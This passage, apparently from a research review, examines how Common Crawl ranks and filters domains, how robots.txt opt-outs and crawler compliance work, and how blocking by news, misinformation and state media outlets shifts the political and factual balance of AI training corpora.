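The direct evidence is thinner. Nagel's slides cite a 2013 talk by Boldi for the claim about spam. The paper by Boldi and Vigna tested whether different measures could pick out relevant pages for 149 search queries in a collection of 25 million web documents. It did not test spam. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmonic centrality scored 0.144 and the best version of PageRank 0.109. When Boldi and Vigna removed links between pages on the same host, PageRank scored higher, at 0.135 compared with 0.129 for harmonic centrality. Common Crawl's graph also leaves out links within a site, so this second test is more relevant, although it ranked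 pages rather than domains. Boldi and Vigna warn that the differences are too small to be statistically reliable. A standard method that looks at the text of the page scored much higher than both measures, at 0.584.

Common Crawl also multiplies each domain's rank by its number of subdomains and treats an exceptionally high result as a sign of spam. In 2021 the highest result came from a domain ranked about 34 millionth, with nearly a million subdomains. Blogspot had five times as many subdomains but a much lower result, because it ranked far closer to the top. Once Common Crawl has identified a few spam domains, it finds others by looking for tight clusters of sites that link to one another. Staff also intervene manually when the crawler gets stuck.

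The subdomain check could catch legitimate sites. A blogging platform in a small language might host hundreds of thousands of blogs and receive few links from outside, which is the pattern the check is designed to detect. There is no public record of this happening, but Common Crawl's slides don't report the check's error rate.

Another option is TrustRank, which spreads scores outwards from a list of trusted sites. Nagel explained in *Page Rank in 2025*, a discussion started by Bertasi (2025), that this method and its opposite, which starts from known spam, need very clean lists. Such lists are hard to get because good sites sometimes link to spam and most spam sites are gone within a month or so. Someone would also have to decide which sites to trust, the kind of judgement about content that Common Crawl mostly leaves to its users.

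### Ranking pages by their value for training

*CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) proposes that a crawler collecting training data should prioritize pages by how useful they would be for training, rather than by links. The paper notes that developers often discard more than 90% of the raw text from a crawl, so a crawler that could identify the pages developers would keep could skip most of the web.

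The crawler Craw4LLM starts from 10,000 random pages and follows their links. It scores each page it finds with a classifier, a small program that estimates how suitable a text is for training. It then follows the links on the 10,000 highest-scoring pages and repeats the process until it has 20 million pages. This works because high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages.

Yu and colleagues simulated Craw4LLM on a stored collection of 900 million English pages rather than running it on the live web. They compared it with two other crawlers, one that prioritized pages with the most incoming links and one that chose pages at random. They also tested versions of these two crawlers that collected 40 million pages and kept the half that the classifier scored highest. They trained a small language model, with 411 million parameters, on each set of 20 million pages and tested it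 on 23 tasks, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge. They compared the results with those of a model trained on a sample from the top-scoring tenth of the whole collection.

| Crawling method | Pages crawled | Score relative to the model trained on the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Craw4LLM | 20 million | 95% |
| Random | 20 million | 78% |
| Random, keeping the best half | 40 million | 88% |
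| Most links | 20 million | 70% |
| Most links, keeping the best half | 40 million | 83% |

Surprisingly, choosing pages by their links did worse than choosing at random. This casts some doubt on the Common Crawl director's argument that going further down the ranking brings in more junk. But the evidence is indirect, because the simulation counted links to individual pages, while Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality, sets page budgets and adjusts for earlier visits. Yu and colleagues also trained only one model for each method, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

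The Craw4LLM paper estimates that the link-based crawler would need 96 million pages to match Craw4LLM, which used 21% of that number. Website owners would see a smaller reduction in crawler traffic, because Craw4LLM has to download a page before it can score it, including pages it ends up not using. Counting all downloaded pages, it needed 48% as many as the link-based crawler.

The method depends on what the classifier treats as good text. Yu and colleagues took theirs from DCLM, an open project on training data. The DCLM team had trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from text that resembles either answers to instructions, mostly written by OpenAI's GPT-4, or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A crawler guided by this classifier would prioritise clear, helpful explanations in the style of a chatbot or a Reddit user. A sermon, a polemic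 or a transcript of oral history could get a low score however valuable it was. Baack criticises similar filters that rely on Reddit votes, because Reddit's users are largely homogeneous and include many members of toxic communities.

Many developers already apply classifiers like this after the crawl. Using one during the crawl would be harder to undo. A developer who disagrees with someone else's filter can now go back to Common Crawl's archive and sort the pages differently, but the archive would not include pages the crawler had rejected, or anything that only those pages linked to. But a little-known site with good explanations could do better than it does now, because it would no longer need many links. Yu and colleagues did not examine viewpoints, and their collection was entirely in English, so their results can't show which effect would be larger.

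### Ranks as a marketing target

Marketers who want chatbots to mention their clients have begun to track sites' harmonic centrality, which until recently mattered to few people outside research. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, describes a free tool by the consultant Metehan Yesilyurt that shows how the ranks of about 18 million domains have changed since 2023. Common Crawl has since added its own lookup tool for the top 1,000 domains (*Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade*, Common Crawl, 2026).

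Common Crawl has encouraged this interest. Burns is its Web Intelligence Lead and also works in search marketing at the software company Intuit. The article suggests that one link from a site in the well-connected core of the web could raise a domain's harmonic centrality more than dozens of links from isolated sites. This is correct, but the article wrongly defines harmonic centrality as how easily a domain can reach others, when it measures how easily others can reach that domain.

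In June, Common Crawl followed up with a free guide for marketers. Burns (2026), in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, summarizes it as "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." This exaggerates, because AI companies also run their own crawlers and get text from other sources. Marketers soon took up the guide. Mohanadasan (2026), in *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*, presented a tool that automates its checks. The marketing agency Relevant Audience, in its summary *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*, repeats the guide's advice to earn links from well-connected sites.

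A better rank probably doesn't make chatbots mention a site more often. LLMrefs' *Common Crawl harmonic centrality is the new metric for AI optimization* claims that rank "translates directly" into visibility, but its only evidence is that Common Crawl uses the measure to set priorities. Yesilyurt is more careful and recommends using the ranks only to compare sites, according to BuzzStream's *What Does Common Crawl Mean for AI Citations?*. The top-ranked domains are also among those that chatbots cite most, but Burns thinks the most likely reason is that they are authoritative. Facebook is one of these domains, but its own pages can't have reached any model through Common Crawl. Live web search explains the pattern better. In preliminary results that Burns reports, chatbots cited the top Google result 46–48% of the time and the tenth result about 20% of the time.

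Even if the marketers are wrong about chatbots, their efforts can distort the crawl. The more people work to raise their sites' harmonic centrality, the less reliably it shows which sites others find worth linking to. Companies, governments and well-funded campaigns can pay for links from prominent sites, while a volunteer newspaper usually can't. A higher score moves each of a site's pages up the list, which can determine whether the crawler takes 30 pages from a 300-page site or all 300. The larger page budget often makes no difference, since a site that size has no use for a limit of 11,000 instead of 1,000.

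Buyers can also acquire existing links by registering expired domains. Other sites often keep linking to a domain after its owner lets it expire, and whoever registers it next inherits those links and the rank that comes with them. Nagel explained the limits of TrustRank in a discussion that began when Bertasi asked for feedback on a project to find expired domains worth buying.

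## How crawlers read and apply robots.txt

A robots.txt file has the same address on every site, so a crawler can check it before requesting any pages. Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994. In 2022, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a formal version, *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. The rules are requests, and the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores them.

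### Reading the file

Suppose a newspaper publishes this file:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /comments/
Allow: /comments/editors-picks/
```

Each group of rules starts with the names of the crawlers it applies to. A crawler looks for its own name and follows the rules in that group. In this file, Googlebot may fetch everything, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers may fetch nothing. The file doesn't name CCBot, so CCBot follows the catch-all group, marked with an asterisk. It may fetch any page outside the comments section, as well as the editors' picks inside it, because the longest matching rule takes precedence.

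A crawler that finds its own name ignores the catch-all group. Googlebot may therefore read all the comments here, although the catch-all group closes most of them. A site owner can open pages by accident this way. If the newspaper added a group for CCBot to close one more folder, it would also open the comments to CCBot, unless it repeated the rule on comments in the new group.

The standard also covers what happens when the crawler can't get the file. If the server answers with an error code in the 400s, which usually means the file doesn't exist, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server doesn't respond or returns a code in the 500s, perhaps because it is overloaded, the crawler must stay away from the whole site. After a long outage, such as 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing and fetch anything.

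Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, requested robots.txt from the websites of 600 start-up companies in October 2026. Of these sites, 73 returned a 400-range error and another 11 gave no usable answer. Seven of the 73 refused the request, possibly because a firewall was blocking automated visitors. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may treat this refusal as permission to crawl the site, although a firewall would probably block its page requests too.

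### Sites that admit only Googlebot

Some sites use a much shorter file:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The owner may only have wanted to appear in Google and keep out everything else that uses up bandwidth. But the second group also blocks CCBot, university archives and any new search engine, even if the owner has never heard of Common Crawl and has no opinion about AI. Earlier studies cited in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that robots.txt files tend to favour the major search engines.

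As *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out, site owners can't block a crawler by name unless they know about it, so they can keep out unknown crawlers only by disallowing all of them. Owners who want to refuse AI training must either update their blocklist whenever a company launches a new crawler or risk shutting out archives and researchers they would welcome.

### Choices for the crawler's engineer

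The standard leaves several decisions to the people who build the crawler or use its output, including which names to honour. CCBot looks for its own name, so a site that blocks only GPTBot still ends up in Common Crawl's archive, where anyone, including OpenAI, can get it. Many sites block other AI crawlers by name but not CCBot. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. Among those that blocked AI crawlers by name, the share that also blocked CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. The true shares are probably higher, because Lawenda took the list of sites mainly from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block it. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 2.75% of the sites missing from Common Crawl's list blocked CCBot, compared with 0.35% of those on it.

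Crawler engineers also decide whether to obey "crawl-delay", a line that specifies how many seconds a crawler should wait between requests. It isn't part of RFC 9309, but many sites use it. With a delay of 30 seconds, a crawler can fetch at most 2,880 pages a day, so it would need 52 days to fetch the 150,000 pages that Common Crawl allowed per host in 2022. This delay makes no difference to a site with a few hundred pages, but it can keep most of a large newspaper's archive out of a crawl. Ignoring the delay brings in more pages but risks overloading the server. Some engineers compromise. Lawenda, for example, obeyed delays only up to ten seconds.

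Crawlers also save time by keeping a copy of the file. The standard recommends using a copy for no more than 24 hours, unless the server is unreachable. A crawler that uses a copy for longer will keep fetching pages the owner has since closed and skipping pages the owner has reopened. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied three websites at their university and found that fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers requested the file at least once a week. The others weren't necessarily following outdated rules, because a crawler that rarely visits a site has little reason to check the file.

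Whether a company uses separate crawlers for training, search and user requests may affect publishers more than any other choice it makes. If the crawlers are separate, a site can refuse training and still appear in AI search results. Of the 569 start-up sites whose rules Mehri and colleagues could determine, 18 blocked at least one training crawler, and 15 of those 18 allowed all the AI search crawlers the researchers checked. Only three of the 569 sites blocked an AI search crawler. Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures visibility in AI search. Young software firms want to be found, so news sites may behave differently.

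If one crawler does several jobs, a site owner has to accept or refuse them together. Such mixed-use crawlers make more than a third of classified crawler requests, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new way to set terms for AI agents. Google partly solves the problem with Google-Extended, a label that doesn't belong to an actual crawler, and Apple has a similar one, Applebot-Extended. Liu and colleagues found that Meta used the same two crawler names for collecting training data and for fetching pages at a user's request, although its documentation gives a separate name for user requests. Sites that depend on search traffic have the most to lose from blocking a mixed-use crawler, so they are likely to allow it even if they object to training.

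### Old captures and new rules

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, checks robots.txt when it crawls. If a newspaper blocks CCBot today, its pages stop entering new crawls, but pages collected in earlier years stay in the archive. A developer who combines crawls going back to 2013 can therefore use a lot of text from sites that now block CCBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured this for FineWeb-Edu, the subset of FineWeb selected for educational quality, in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). They sampled 25,000 addresses per release from popular domains. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, were blocking Common Crawl from those same pages.

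Dataset builders can instead apply current robots.txt rules to old captures. The Swiss team behind the open model Apertus did this for the model's first version (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*). They ranked domains by how much text each contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, took the top million English domains and the top million others, and downloaded their robots.txt files in January 2025. If a file blocked any of 11 AI-related user-agent names, or all crawlers, they removed the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. They kept the text of sites that had no robots.txt file or were no longer online.

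This removed about 8% of the English tokens (FineWeb-Edu shrank from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion) and 4% of the multilingual ones (FineWeb-2 shrank from 47 to 45 trillion). Outside English, the losses were mainly in the major European languages, so the filter slightly increased the share of smaller languages. The 8% is much lower than Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 20%, even though Apertus honoured more crawler names. This is probably because they sampled popular sites, which block more often, and because the two checks were seven months apart.

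The Apertus team removed many more documents by honouring blocks on many crawlers than it would have by honouring blocks on CCBot alone. CCBot was blocked for only 64% of the removed English documents and 50% of those in other languages.

The main argument for retroactive filtering is that a publisher could hardly have refused AI training in 2015, when almost nobody knew about it. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), a related study by Fan and colleagues, uses the newest robots.txt because owners can change their minds at any time. But this method lets whoever holds a domain today decide whether everything published there earlier can be used for training. A company or government that took over a critical newspaper's domain could withdraw years of the paper's reporting by adding two lines to robots.txt. The former owners of a closed newspaper whose site is offline can't withdraw anything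 this way.

Retroactive checks can also remove a lot of obscure knowledge. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of models' factual knowledge, dropped questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that had opted out using Google's, OpenAI's or Anthropic's controls. This cut the test from 2,664 questions to 1,855. Many of the questions were about niche facts that appear on only a few websites.

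### Do AI crawlers comply?

Liu and colleagues set up two small websites, one with a robots.txt file that disallowed all crawlers and another with a file that disallowed AI crawlers by name. They linked to both from pages they controlled and logged visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Of the nine AI crawlers that visited, seven obeyed the rules, including CCBot, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Meta's training crawler. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read robots.txt and ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without reading it.

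They also asked AI assistants to open the two sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products obeyed the rules. Third-party apps in ChatGPT's app store used 23 different crawlers, but only one of these read robots.txt and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it.

Kim and colleagues ran a larger test on a busy university website in early 2025. They replaced its robots.txt with three stricter versions in turn, each for two weeks. The first specified a 30-second delay between requests, the second allowed most crawlers into only one section, and the third barred them from the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search engines. The table shows how much of each crawler's activity followed the rules.

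| Crawler | 30-second delay | One section only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. Average compliance across all bots fell from 62% for the 30-second delay between requests to 26% for the full ban. But many bots already waited that long before the rule was introduced, so the 62% figure overstates obedience.

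The two studies agree on GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Bytespider when robots.txt closes the whole site, but disagree sharply on Applebot, which obeyed in Liu and colleagues' test. Impostors may explain the difference, because any program can call itself Applebot. Kim and colleagues grouped visits by the name each visitor gave, while Liu and colleagues also checked visitors' internet addresses where they could. Kim and colleagues attribute some apparent violations to impostors, so their 4% figure for Applebot isn't good evidence that Apple ignores robots.txt.

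In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a site goes offline or blocks crawlers after they have already visited. They built 20 websites that gave every visitor different details, such as a different home town for the same fictional person. When a chatbot repeated one of these details, they could tell which crawler had supplied it. They then took half the sites offline and closed the rest to all crawlers through robots.txt. Of 18 chatbots, 12 still returned content from both groups.

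The experiment shows how hard it is for a site to control where its text goes. Ten of the chatbots returned details that the sites had given only to search engine crawlers, in many cases ones run by other companies. Blocking the AI companies' own crawlers wouldn't have prevented this. The experiment doesn't show that the crawlers broke the rules, because the chatbots may have used copies made earlier. It also tested live search, not training.

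The evidence suggests that the best-known American crawlers mostly obey a full ban. Robots.txt therefore affects which pages models are trained on, and a ban gives developers who ignore it an advantage in collecting the banned pages. However, both tests are more than a year old, and neither could detect a company collecting pages under a false name or buying them from someone else.

### Requests after capture

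Publishers that want their old pages removed from Common Crawl have to request it. In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that Common Crawl had told publishers it was carrying out their removal requests, but that the material was still in the archive. Common Crawl disputed the magazine's account and defended its record on transparency.

Deletion is awkward because each archive file holds pages from many sites, and the index records where in the file each page begins. Common Crawl also has an opt-out registry for such requests, but it can help only if developers check it. Neither a registry entry nor a deletion changes copies developers have already downloaded or corpora such as FineWeb.

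### Where the law gives the file force

In the United States, it is unclear whether ignoring robots.txt has legal consequences. A federal appeals court ruled that the main US computer crime law did not cover scraping of LinkedIn by the company hiQ, but suggested that website owners might sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or interference with their property. Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, argue that a crawler's operator can enter into a contract by reading the file and then taking the pages. Other scholars disagree, and Chang and He accept that only litigation can settle the question. They also read an earlier case against Google as implying that a site with no exclusion rules has given permission.

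European Union law is clearer. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. For online content, the reservation can be machine-readable. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt, though signing doesn't prove that they comply with copyright law.

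Courts have not settled what counts as a valid reservation. According to Lawenda, a Budapest court accepted robots.txt as a valid reservation in a case about a search engine, while an Amsterdam court found that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. A Hamburg court said it was disputed whether a statement in ordinary language is enough. Germany's highest civil court scheduled a hearing in the Hamburg case for September 2026 and had not ruled by October.

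It is also unsettled whether a setting chosen by a software company counts as the rightholder's decision. This matters because Shoptet, a platform for online shops, produced 78% of the opt-outs Lawenda found on the Czech list and 70% on the Slovak one. Its default setting adds a line to each shop's robots.txt that permits search but refuses AI training. Shoptet appears to have introduced the line in a single update in August or September 2026.

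Shoptet's line uses Content Signals, a format that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced in 2025. The format separates what a crawler may fetch from what anyone may do with the text afterwards. A crawler that reads only the allow and disallow rules would still collect the page, so the developer would have to check for the signal before training.

Several other formats exist, and developers have no agreed list of which to obey. The European Commission consulted on such a list from December 2025 to January 2026 but had not published one by October 2026. An IETF working group set up in 2025 is developing a common vocabulary for stating preferences about how AI uses content.

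## Which outlets refuse AI crawlers

The best-known crawlers mostly obey a full ban, so which sites ban them affects what developers can collect. Few sites of any kind banned them before 2023. In September 2022, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2.6% of sites with a politically balanced audience and 3.0% of sites with a one-sided audience blocked CCBot.

More reputable news sites began banning AI crawlers after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tracked this in old copies of robots.txt files from the Internet Archive. Among reputable news sites, 23% banned at least one AI crawler in September 2023, 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%.

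*Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of 14,000 websites by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, found the same rise in restrictions in training data. Restrictions covered 3% of the text from news sites in April 2023 and 45% a year later, according to the summary in *Web Data Increasingly Off Limits*. The audit also covered terms of service, which crawlers don't read. With those included, 45% of the whole C4 corpus was off limits, compared with 5% under robots.txt alone.

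### The newest rates

Blocking rates depend heavily on which sites a study counts. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, tracks 504 publishers. FT Strategies, the consulting arm of the Financial Times, chose 70 large publishers to show a range of practices. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reports BuzzStream's check of almost 100 top British and American news sites. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, from Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, covers popular sites of every kind.

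| Sample | Date | Crawler blocked | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 news publishers | 2026 | CCBot | 41.3% |
| 504 news publishers | 2026 | GPTBot | 38.1% |
| 70 large publishers | July 2026 | GPTBot | 56% |
| Almost 100 top UK and US news sites | January 2026 | At least one training crawler | 79% |
| 11,100 popular pages of all kinds | 2026 | At least one AI crawler, by name | 12.7% |

Half of the news publishers that IPTC tracks block no AI crawlers, while a quarter block more than 20. They block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, more often than any other crawler on IPTC's list. Many of the Central European sites in Lawenda's study blocked other AI crawlers but forgot CCBot. News publishers evidently know about it, so Common Crawl may lose more news than any one company's crawler.

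### Political leaning and accuracy

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined crawler restrictions on the million most visited websites from 2023 to 2025. A quarter of the top thousand restricted AI crawlers, compared with a tenth of the full million. News outlets were much stricter than the average site, and 34.2% of them blocked GPTBot. The study also compared 3,668 news outlets by their ratings for political leaning and factual reporting.

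| Outlets | Block GPTBot | Leave it some access |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% | 95.9% |
| Highly factual | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| Low factual | 3.7% | 96.3% |

At these rates, if GPTBot obeys every ban, it can read 42 of every 100 neutral outlets and about 96 of every 100 right-leaning ones. If all the outlets publish the same amount, a 1:1 mix of neutral and right-leaning text on the web becomes about 1:2.3 in the crawl. The same calculation for highly factual and low-factual outlets gives about 1:2.2.

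The effect on a real corpus is probably smaller, because the calculation assumes that the developer uses no text from before the bans, buys none from publishers and finds no copies on other sites. If half the text dates from before the bans, the ratio falls to about 1:1.4. The calculation also assumes that outlets are equal in size, which may understate the effect. Large outlets block more often than small ones, so the bans may cover more than 58% of what neutral outlets publish.

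Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used a second scale, which places about 15,200 websites according to whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. Balanced sites again blocked GPTBot most often, at 18.5%, but hyperpartisan sites on the left and right blocked it at nearly the same rate, 7.3% and 7.0%. At these rates, blocking changes a 1:1 mix of balanced and right-wing sites to only 1:1.14. The rates are much lower than on the first scale, probably because the list includes many sites that aren't news outlets.

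Both scales suggest that centrist outlets are withdrawing from AI crawls faster than outlets at the political extremes. Only the outlet ratings suggest that left-leaning outlets are withdrawing faster than right-leaning ones.

The biggest right-leaning newspapers often refuse AI crawlers too. Tobitt reports that the Daily Mail, The Telegraph and the New York Post blocked every AI crawler in BuzzStream's check, as did the BBC and The New York Times. Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report allowed them all, but so did The Independent and Politico. The 4.1% figure may therefore describe conservative newspapers less well than it describes the many smaller right-leaning websites that raters also cover.

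Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) give some support to this explanation in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*. They studied 8,082 rated outlets and counted blocks on the crawlers that AI companies use for search and user requests, excluding training crawlers such as GPTBot. Newspapers made up 26% of the sample but 47–96% of the outlets that blocked, depending on the AI company. The smallest fifth of outlets made up at most 8% of those that blocked. Blocking also varied with political leaning, though politics may not have been the cause. Neutral and centre-left outlets were 52% of the sample and 75–92% of those that blocked.

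Zhou and colleagues also weighted each outlet by its 2022 search traffic instead of treating all outlets as equal in size. As other outlets blocked ChatGPT and Perplexity, the average outlet still open to them became more right-leaning and less factual. The averages for outlets open to Gemini barely changed.

### Hyperpartisan text in FineWeb

Blocking rates show only what a crawler is allowed to collect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined what ended up in FineWeb and found that hyperpartisan sites' share of tokens rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. These must be shares of the text from sites on the Twitter-based scale, since most of the web has no score.

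The paper's discussion section reports much larger changes after 2023, with increases of 54.6% for hyperpartisan sites on the left and 43.5% for those on the right, and a decrease of 11.3% for balanced sites. But a rise from 27.7% to 31.0% is a relative increase of only 12%, and it reduces the balanced share by less than 5%. The larger figures compare the periods before and after 2023, which may explain part of the difference. The paper's listing shows no revision since October 2025.

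The smaller increase fits the blocking rates better. If hyperpartisan sites supply 27.7% of the text, and bans remove 18.5% of the balanced text and about 7% of the hyperpartisan text, the hyperpartisan share rises to 30.4%, close to the 31.0% in FineWeb. This calculation uses the blocking rates for GPTBot. FineWeb depends on CCBot, for which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report a similar pattern. The match could still be a coincidence, and they don't claim that blocking caused the rise.

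To find out what the hyperpartisan text is about, the researchers sampled five million sentences from each group in the mid-2025 release and looked for pairs of words that appeared together more often than in balanced text. On the left, these included "climate" and "change", "union" and "workers", and "student" and "Yale". On the right, they included "Donald" and "Trump", "pro" and "life", and "Jesus" and "God". The word "immigrant" tended to appear with "detention" on the left and "illegal" on the right.

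Some of these pairs probably come from university and church websites. Democrats share university sites more often, and Republicans share church sites more often, so a scale based on sharing can count both as hyperpartisan even if they publish little about politics. Part of any increase in "hyperpartisan" text is therefore probably material such as lecture notices and sermons.

In other respects, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that Common Crawl resembles the million most visited sites, with a similar mix of topics and languages. The comparison is unreliable for Chinese, because the list of popular sites comes from users of Google's Chrome browser, which few people in China use. A developer who checked only topics and languages would miss a political shift among news sites.

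### Misinformation sites

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones banned at least one of 63 AI crawlers from the whole site. Including sites without the file, which are open to all crawlers, lowers the figures to 58% and 7%. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) found that, in a larger sample of 9,611 publishers, 47% of highly factual outlets and 8% of low-factual ones restricted at least one AI crawler.

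Popularity explains some of the gap, but apparently not all. Of the 14 working misinformation sites among the 10,000 most visited websites, four banned at least one AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general and half the rate for reputable ones, though 14 sites are too few for a firm conclusion.

Besides using robots.txt, a site can also refuse a crawler by setting its server to block requests that carry the crawler's name. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by requesting each site's home page under a neutral name, then as ClaudeBot, and then as Anthropic-AI, another name that many sites block.

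| Server refuses | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Both | 16.9% | 9.8% |

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites disappears for ClaudeBot. Nearly half of the reputable sites that refused both names also banned both in robots.txt, but only one of the 56 misinformation sites did. Perhaps hosting companies or security services set up many of the misinformation sites' blocks, and the owners never made a decision about AI.

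These server blocks prevent a crawler from storing a page even when robots.txt permits it. In May 2025, 42% of reputable sites with a robots.txt file used it to ban ClaudeBot, compared with 3% of misinformation sites, a ratio of 14 to 1. When server blocks are also counted, roughly 40–65% of reputable sites refused ClaudeBot, compared with 26–28% of misinformation sites. These figures are ranges because some sites use both methods and the published data don't give the overlap for ClaudeBot alone. Even so, the gap in access was probably closer to 2 to 1. Studies based only on robots.txt may therefore overstate how open misinformation sites are.

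### State media

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They define state media as any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, which includes both Russia's RT and the BBC. They used the State Media Monitor database to classify each outlet as editorially independent or controlled.

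In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in mid-2025. Most of the change came in two jumps. In 2016, pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while those from independent outlets held steady. From late 2024, pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of their former number, while those from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this second jump to independent outlets opting out of crawls.

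The 93% figure is easy to misread as a flood of propaganda. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages by 2025. Multiplying the shares gives a clearer picture:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | Early 2017 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.60% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.36% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.24% | 0.01% |

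Controlled outlets had about half the share in 2025 that they had in 2017. Independent public broadcasters had nearly vanished.

Opting out is a plausible cause of the drop, since the BBC, for example, blocks every AI crawler that BuzzStream checked. The drop came somewhat late for this explanation, because most of the reputable news sites that now block CCBot were already doing so by May 2024, but a few very large broadcasters that began blocking later could account for it. Outlets in Australia, Britain and Canada together supplied 18 million of the English pages, so one new line in a robots.txt file could remove many pages. Changes in how Common Crawl selects pages may also have contributed.

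Another problem is that Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from independent to controlled. This matters because the United States supplied more English pages than any other country, and 58% of them now count as controlled. The controlled share still rises under the 2022 labels, from 33% to 82%, so the relabelling makes the trend look stronger but doesn't create it.

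Controlled outlets also don't share one viewpoint. For a case study of the war in Ukraine, Li and colleagues compared English articles from Russian and Ukrainian outlets with the "controlled" label. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. There were 215,984 Russian articles and only 4,066 Ukrainian ones, a ratio of about 53 to 1. A single count of controlled pages would not show this imbalance.

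State media make up a much larger share of pages in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, and controlled outlets account for more than half of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages. In Māori and Scottish Gaelic, state media supply 6–7% of pages, all from independent broadcasters. These figures end in mid-2024, before the sharp fall in English. If these broadcasters also opted out, each language would lose a noticeable part of its training text, and there may be little to replace it.

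### Why some outlets refuse

None of these studies shows that an outlet's politics makes it refuse crawlers. Politically neutral outlets also tend to be larger and more accurate, and many sell subscriptions, so any of these traits could be the cause. The Media Bias/Fact Check ratings also rely partly on human judgement and cover mainly English-language sources. Its raters may rate established newsrooms more favourably, and those are also the newsrooms with staff to maintain a long list of banned crawlers.

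Revenue probably explains much of the difference between outlets that block AI crawlers and those that don't. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at The Telegraph, told BuzzStream that publishers block them because "there's almost no value exchange", Tobitt reports. Chatbots send few readers to the sites, and most AI companies don't pay for the text. A newspaper that sells subscriptions loses money if a chatbot retells its reporting. A campaign group or a government broadcaster mostly wants to spread its message and has little reason to block crawlers. The Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* noted in 2024 that some commercial publishers also want chatbots to feature their journalism.

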